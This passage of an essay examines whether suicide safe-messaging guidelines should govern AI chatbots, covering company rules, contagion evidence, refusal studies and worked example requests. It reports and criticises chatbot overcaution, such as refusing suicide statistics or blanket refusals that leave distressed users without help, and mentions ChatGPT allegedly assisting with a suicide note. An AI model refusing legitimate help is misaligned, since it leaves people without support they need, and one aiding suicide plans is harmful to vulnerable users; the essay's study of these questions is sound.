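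| ChatGPT on past mass attacks | Some details restricted for everyone | Restricted | Restricted |
| Meta's Llama Guard, if a developer uses it | Not named | Restricted | Restricted |
| xAI's ban on harm to human life | Not named | Restricted | Restricted |
| Online Safety Act on suicide, self-harm and challenges, for children | Not named | Restricted | Restricted |
| Online Safety Act on serious violence, for children | Restricted if realistic | Restricted | Restricted |
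| SB 243 on suicide and self-harm | Probably restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

The entry for SB 243 is uncertain because the law refers broadly to suicide and self-harm "content". Read literally, that could include a sad poem or a summary of *Hamlet*. An operator worried about lawsuits might block both.

Few of the rules refer to research on imitation. OpenAI says its teen policies draw on research on developmental differences between teenagers and adults, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles. SB 243 requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but that requirement doesn't address whether depictions cause them. The clearest reference to imitation was in the rules for OpenAI's Sora feed, which mentioned dangerous challenges that minors were likely to copy.

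The rules on depiction are not strictest where the evidence is strongest. Studies of suicides after celebrity deaths are much more consistent than studies of whether mass shootings prompt others, yet ChatGPT can depict a suicide for an adult novelist and is supposed to withhold details of past attacks from everyone. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a single attack can kill many people and few users need a detailed comparison of massacres, while a ban on depicting suicide would affect a great deal of literature. Restricting instructions is simpler to justify, because a story, a news report or a lesson rarely needs a usable method.

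## The proposal to apply safe messaging to AI models

AI companies' rules rarely cite research on imitation, but some clinicians and researchers want suicide-prevention practice to shape what AI models write. An April 2026 commentary in the Canadian Medical Association Journal argued for this approach in conversational AI, and several other groups have made similar proposals.

Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. She wants chatbots to always withhold information about methods, avoid romanticising suicide, and share true accounts of how people got through a crisis, all of which resembles the advice to journalists. She also wants chatbots to connect users to a crisis line and suggest ways of calming down during the call, which newspapers cannot do. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology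 Industry* from the Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, asks companies to block content about lethal means and to guide users towards trained people without shutting them out.

In March 2026, more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups discussed the subject at OpenAI's New York offices. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants broadly agreed it is not enough for each company to test its own models against its own standards.

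The case for applying safe-messaging rules to AI models rests on four premises:

1. Some depictions of dangerous acts lead more people to carry them out.
2. Changing those depictions reduces the harm.
3. What AI models produce affects people in similar ways.
4. AI models can follow such rules without causing greater harm.

### What the older evidence supports

The strongest evidence that a depiction can cause harm concerns news of celebrity suicides. After such news, suicides rise by an estimated 13%, and suicides by the reported method rise by an estimated 30%. Evidence of harm from fiction comes mainly from one television series, and researchers disagree about whether mass shootings prompt others at all. These findings are a good reason to avoid prominent, detailed accounts of a suicide, but not to stop a model from mentioning suicide.

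It is less certain that better depictions save lives. Guidelines have changed how journalists write, but the combined results of studies of deaths are compatible with either a substantial fall or a moderate rise. Supporters can reply that a rule needs little evidence if it does little harm. That reply is weaker for AI models, because a clumsy rule can end a whole conversation rather than just remove a sentence, as an editor would.

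The evidence is more direct for messages to people already in distress. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, describe a randomised study on a social media platform. Some users received only a standard message about crisis lines, while others received an enhanced response with a brief, structured exercise. The second group's hopelessness fell further, and they were more than twice as likely to use the resources provided.

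Schleider and Morris conclude that a chatbot should offer a distressed teenager a tested exercise of this kind outside the chat instead of improvising therapy. An independent trial would be valuable, because Schleider and Morris both worked on some of the research they cite, and Morris runs Koko, which has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI. The study also measured only whether people used the resources, not whether they were safer months later.

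### A news story and a private reply

The proposal's least tested premise is that AI output is similar to older media. *Helping or Hurting* (2018) explains that most research on the Werther effect concerns large populations that passively read or watch the same reports, while other studies follow contagion within small groups. A private conversation with a chatbot differs from both settings.

| | News story | Private reply from a chatbot |
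|---|---|---|
| Reach | Up to millions of people within days | One person |
| Tailoring | Everyone gets the same text | The reply can reflect the user's age, troubles and earlier messages |
| Dialogue | Readers cannot ask the story for more | The user can ask for more detail, reassurance or approval |
| Chance to notice distress | The editor does not know who is reading | The user may say so, or show signs of it |

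A chatbot's reply does not report a real death, so it gives readers nobody to imitate in the way the Werther effect describes. This is a fair objection to using the 13% figure for chatbots, but some proposed causes of imitation do not depend on a real death. A reader may recall a description of a method in a later crisis, whoever wrote it. Identification might even be stronger with a chatbot, which can give the hero of a story the reader's own age, school and worries. Researchers do not appear to have tested either possibility with AI-written stories. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* describes the wider evidence on conversational AI and mental health as preliminary.

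Chatbot replies can cause a large harm in total even though each reaches only one person. In a hypothetical example, ten million people read a report of a celebrity's suicide. About 100 of them would have died by suicide in the next month anyway, and the report raises that number by 10%, to 110. In the same month, 10,000 people in severe distress have a bad conversation with a chatbot. Ten of them would have died by suicide anyway, and the conversations double that number to 20. The report and the chatbot each cause ten extra deaths, at a rate of one per million readers for the report and one per thousand users for the chatbot.

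A chatbot's effect on suicides would be much harder to detect than the effect of news reports. Researchers can pool data from the months after many celebrity suicides because each report has a date. Harmful chatbot conversations happen every day, so there are no separate periods before and after them to compare.

Preventing the two harms also takes different work. An editor can fix a harmful report by changing one text, while a chatbot company has to recognise 10,000 conversations among hundreds of millions or change how its model replies to everyone.

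On the other hand, a chatbot may be able to tell who needs care, whereas newspapers have to write for their most vulnerable readers because they can't identify them. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a chatbot called Sona, which had instructions to ask a direct question about safety when several indirect signs, such as hopelessness and social withdrawal, appeared together. Another AI model then read the whole conversation, and if it found evidence of risk, it sent an alert for a clinician to assess. Most general-purpose chatbots have no clinician to alert, but they can still ask users directly about their safety.

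Noticing distress is easier than predicting a death. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If clinicians cannot pick out those three or four, a chatbot can't either. But it can ask how someone is and offer help without making that prediction, because doing so is appropriate for all hundred. Prediction matters more if the company plans a drastic response, such as calling the police.

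Gatekeeper training teaches people such as teachers and religious leaders to recognise warning signs, ask directly about suicide, and connect the person with help. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the model for chatbots. It suits a conversation better than journalists' guidelines on headlines and photographs, which do not explain what to do when the reader replies.

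Safe messaging is not a proven remedy. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. Safe messaging is therefore most useful for deciding what a model's stories, summaries and explanations should leave out, while gatekeeper training is a better starting point for the model's replies to someone in distress.

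### What refusal costs

The easiest way for a company to keep its model from writing anything dangerous about suicide is to make it refuse the subject. Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some companies have done roughly this, mainly to avoid liability. In their view, a standard referral can be useless to someone who cannot afford the service or has had a bad experience with it. A teenager opening up for the first time may feel dismissed and not try again. Saltz and Leibowicz add that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a sudden refusal after a long, warm conversation can itself cause psychological harm.

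A rule against any discussion of suicide notes would have blocked the help with a note that ChatGPT allegedly offered Adam Raine, but it would also have blocked a reply that one woman believes saved her life. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes her anonymous essay. She is a software engineer and mother who showed ChatGPT her suicide note, and the chatbot argued passionately against the note's reasoning. We can't know what would have happened without that reply, and people who died after receiving a bad one can't describe their experience.

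These are good arguments against reflexive refusal, but not against safe messaging. Reporting guidelines ask journalists to write about suicide carefully, not to avoid it, and a chatbot that refuses the subject cannot correct a myth or tell a story of recovery.

It is unclear how much harm refusals do. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. With so few participants, neither average is clearly different from the neutral midpoint of 4, even though the examples came from news reports and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Participants rated the long-term effects more favourably than the short-term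 ones, which may be because a refusal hurts at the time but sends some people to better help.

Some over-refusal has already disappeared. In the RAND Corporation's 2025 test, Google's Gemini refused to give the number of Americans who die by suicide each year. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to five chatbots in March 2026, asking each one 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the developer interface. The apps directly answered 99.4% of questions about statistics and policy.

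Other answers varied more. Four of the apps nearly always gave advice to someone who reported suicidal thoughts, but the Grok app never did in 100 attempts. Grok gave advice every time through the developer interface, so something in the app was probably blocking the advice. The apps directly answered 4.6% of the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, while the developer interfaces directly answered 24.8%. A safeguard in an app can therefore block useful answers as well as dangerous ones, and a homework app built on the same model may lack both the protection and the over-refusal.

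Refusals can also outnumber unsafe answers. In *CR4T*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,052 replies from four small models, mostly to prompts from child-safety tests, and found 237 refusals and 25 unsafe replies. Their system rewrites both kinds for teenagers. Its rule for self-harm, based partly on the original Papageno study, is to remove details of methods, acknowledge distress and encourage coping. The system turned 68% of the refused or unsafe replies into safe, engaged ones. It did so for 21 of the 29 self-harm replies (72%), a small sample.

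An and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which is too strict for tests that include requests for help with dangerous or illegal acts. Their results still show the value of intervening selectively. When the system rewrote only the faulty replies, 3.8% of the final replies were refusals, compared with 9.1% when it rewrote every reply.

Making models refuse less can make faulty replies more common. When Goel and colleagues told models which suicidal themes a post contained, Llama's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 13% to 1%, but more of its replies had faults. Suppressing refusals inside two models also increased faulty replies in five of six comparisons. The clinicians' instructions, however, reduced both refusals and faults in the models that had refused most. This is the best evidence that a model can follow careful rules without refusing to help people, although nobody measured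 the effects on users.

Newer chatbots no longer refuse outright in most cases, but they may respond badly when a user turns down help. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first "no", while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

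How often a chatbot repeated the referral is not enough to rank it. The Claude models rarely repeated it but kept asking whether the user was safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked about safety once the user changed the subject. Almost none of the chatbots tried to find out why the user would not accept help, and only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek it asked about obstacles. The test used the developer interface, so the companies' own apps may behave differently. A real person would also probably not have repeated the same refusals.

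The people who argue for more engagement have interests too. Several of Kaveladze's co-authors work or worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and the paper suggests protecting companies from liability if they follow agreed guidelines. This protection could encourage better replies, but it could also leave a bereaved family without a legal remedy if the company followed weak guidelines.

Refusals also affect people who are not in crisis. A novelist may want help with a grim scene, and a chatbot that treats every dark chapter as a sign of crisis can't edit the book well. A researcher studying newspaper reports needs a model that can classify passages that break every guideline. A woman whose brother has died by suicide may be at risk herself, and a refusal to discuss his death would add to her isolation if other people already avoid the subject. The novelist and the bereaved sister lose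 little if the model leaves out a usable method. The researcher may need the original text, so a company could give verified research teams wider access than ordinary users.

A blanket refusal can also cause as many deaths as it prevents. Suppose 10,000 people mention suicide to a chatbot and 100 of them want a method. If refusing everyone saves one of the 100 but leads one of the other 9,900 to give up on help and die, the total number of deaths is unchanged. Refusing only the requests for methods would keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

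### Five requests

The reporting guidelines apply differently to different requests. The table covers five invented ones.

| Request | What transfers | What needs changing | What does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist's scene | Leave out usable methods; avoid a romantic death or a single cause | Keep any details of help outside the story | Rules on headlines and news photographs |
| A memorial text | Leave out the method; say "died by suicide" | Offer help to the writer, and perhaps in the printed programme | The rule against photographs |
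| A question about statistics | Give accurate figures; avoid talk of an epidemic | Mention help briefly, not in every answer | Advice on suicide notes and interviews |
| A teenager's disclosure | Withhold methods; offer hope and sources of help | Respond to her and ask about safety before listing services | Rules on headlines, photographs and placement |
| A stunt video | Leave out instructions; don't make the danger look glamorous | Judge whether viewers could copy the act itself | Helplines and wording about suicide |

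An adult novelist asks for a chapter in which a woman learns that her husband, a farmer, has died by suicide. The model can convey her shock and guilt, and perhaps the debts, back pain and loneliness that preceded his death, without describing a method closely enough to copy. A helpline number mid-chapter would be absurd, though the publisher might print one at the back of the book. Only the novelist will read the reply, but thousands may read the book, so the advice for broadcasters is relevant. If the novelist has also been writing about his own despair, the model should ask how he is doing, whatever it then does with the scene.

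Suppose a woman asks a model for a short tribute to read at the funeral of her brother, who died by suicide. Photographs of him belong at the funeral, whatever the advice to newspapers. The recommendation against romanticising the death is harder to apply, because relatives often want to say that the person is at peace now. A vulnerable mourner could take this to mean that suicide solved his problems. The model could suggest a line about how much he will be missed instead, briefly explain the suggestion, and leave the choice to her. It should be more insistent if the tribute is for a school assembly, where many of his friends will be listening. It should also ask how she is coping.

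If a student asks how many Americans die by suicide each year, the model should answer that about 49,000 did in 2023, the figure Cantor and colleagues give, and might add the rate per 100,000 people so that the student can compare years. One line about where to find help is reasonable, but the model doesn't need to repeat it in every answer if the student asks 20 questions for an essay. Telling the student which methods are most often fatal would be closer to instruction. The model can explain why prevention workers try to limit access to dangerous means without ranking methods.

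Suppose a 15-year-old tells a model that she wishes she weren't alive and that nobody knows. The model should first acknowledge what she has written and ask whether she is in immediate danger, then name a crisis service and help her think of an adult she could tell. A list of telephone numbers suits the start of a newspaper story, but it could feel like a dismissal as the first response in a conversation.

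If she says she can't call anyone, the model should ask why rather than keep repeating the crisis line's number. She may be afraid that her parents will hear her through the wall, in which case she could text a crisis line. The model can keep talking to her, but it should not promise to keep her danger secret or present itself as a replacement for other people. If she might act on her thoughts soon, it should urge her to contact emergency services or wake an adult at once.

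Suppose a user asks a video generator for a ten-second clip of a boy riding a bicycle off a garage roof and landing unhurt. A news report on a suicide can leave out the method, but here the dangerous act is the whole video. Suicide reporting guidelines are therefore less useful than the questions film classifiers ask about whether a child could copy the act and whether it looks safe and fun. The generator could instead show the boy on a flying bicycle above the clouds, or have him look over the edge of the roof and climb back down.

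The clip could also reach more people than the other AI outputs, because the user may post it where millions of children will see it. This makes the comparison with older media closer than it is for a private chat. Saltz and Leibowicz concentrate on text and say that other forms of AI need their own analysis. There is also less evidence on copied stunts than on suicide reports, and most stunt videos are harmless entertainment. A company would do best to block realistic clips only when the act is easy for a child to copy and likely to cause serious injury, as it is here.
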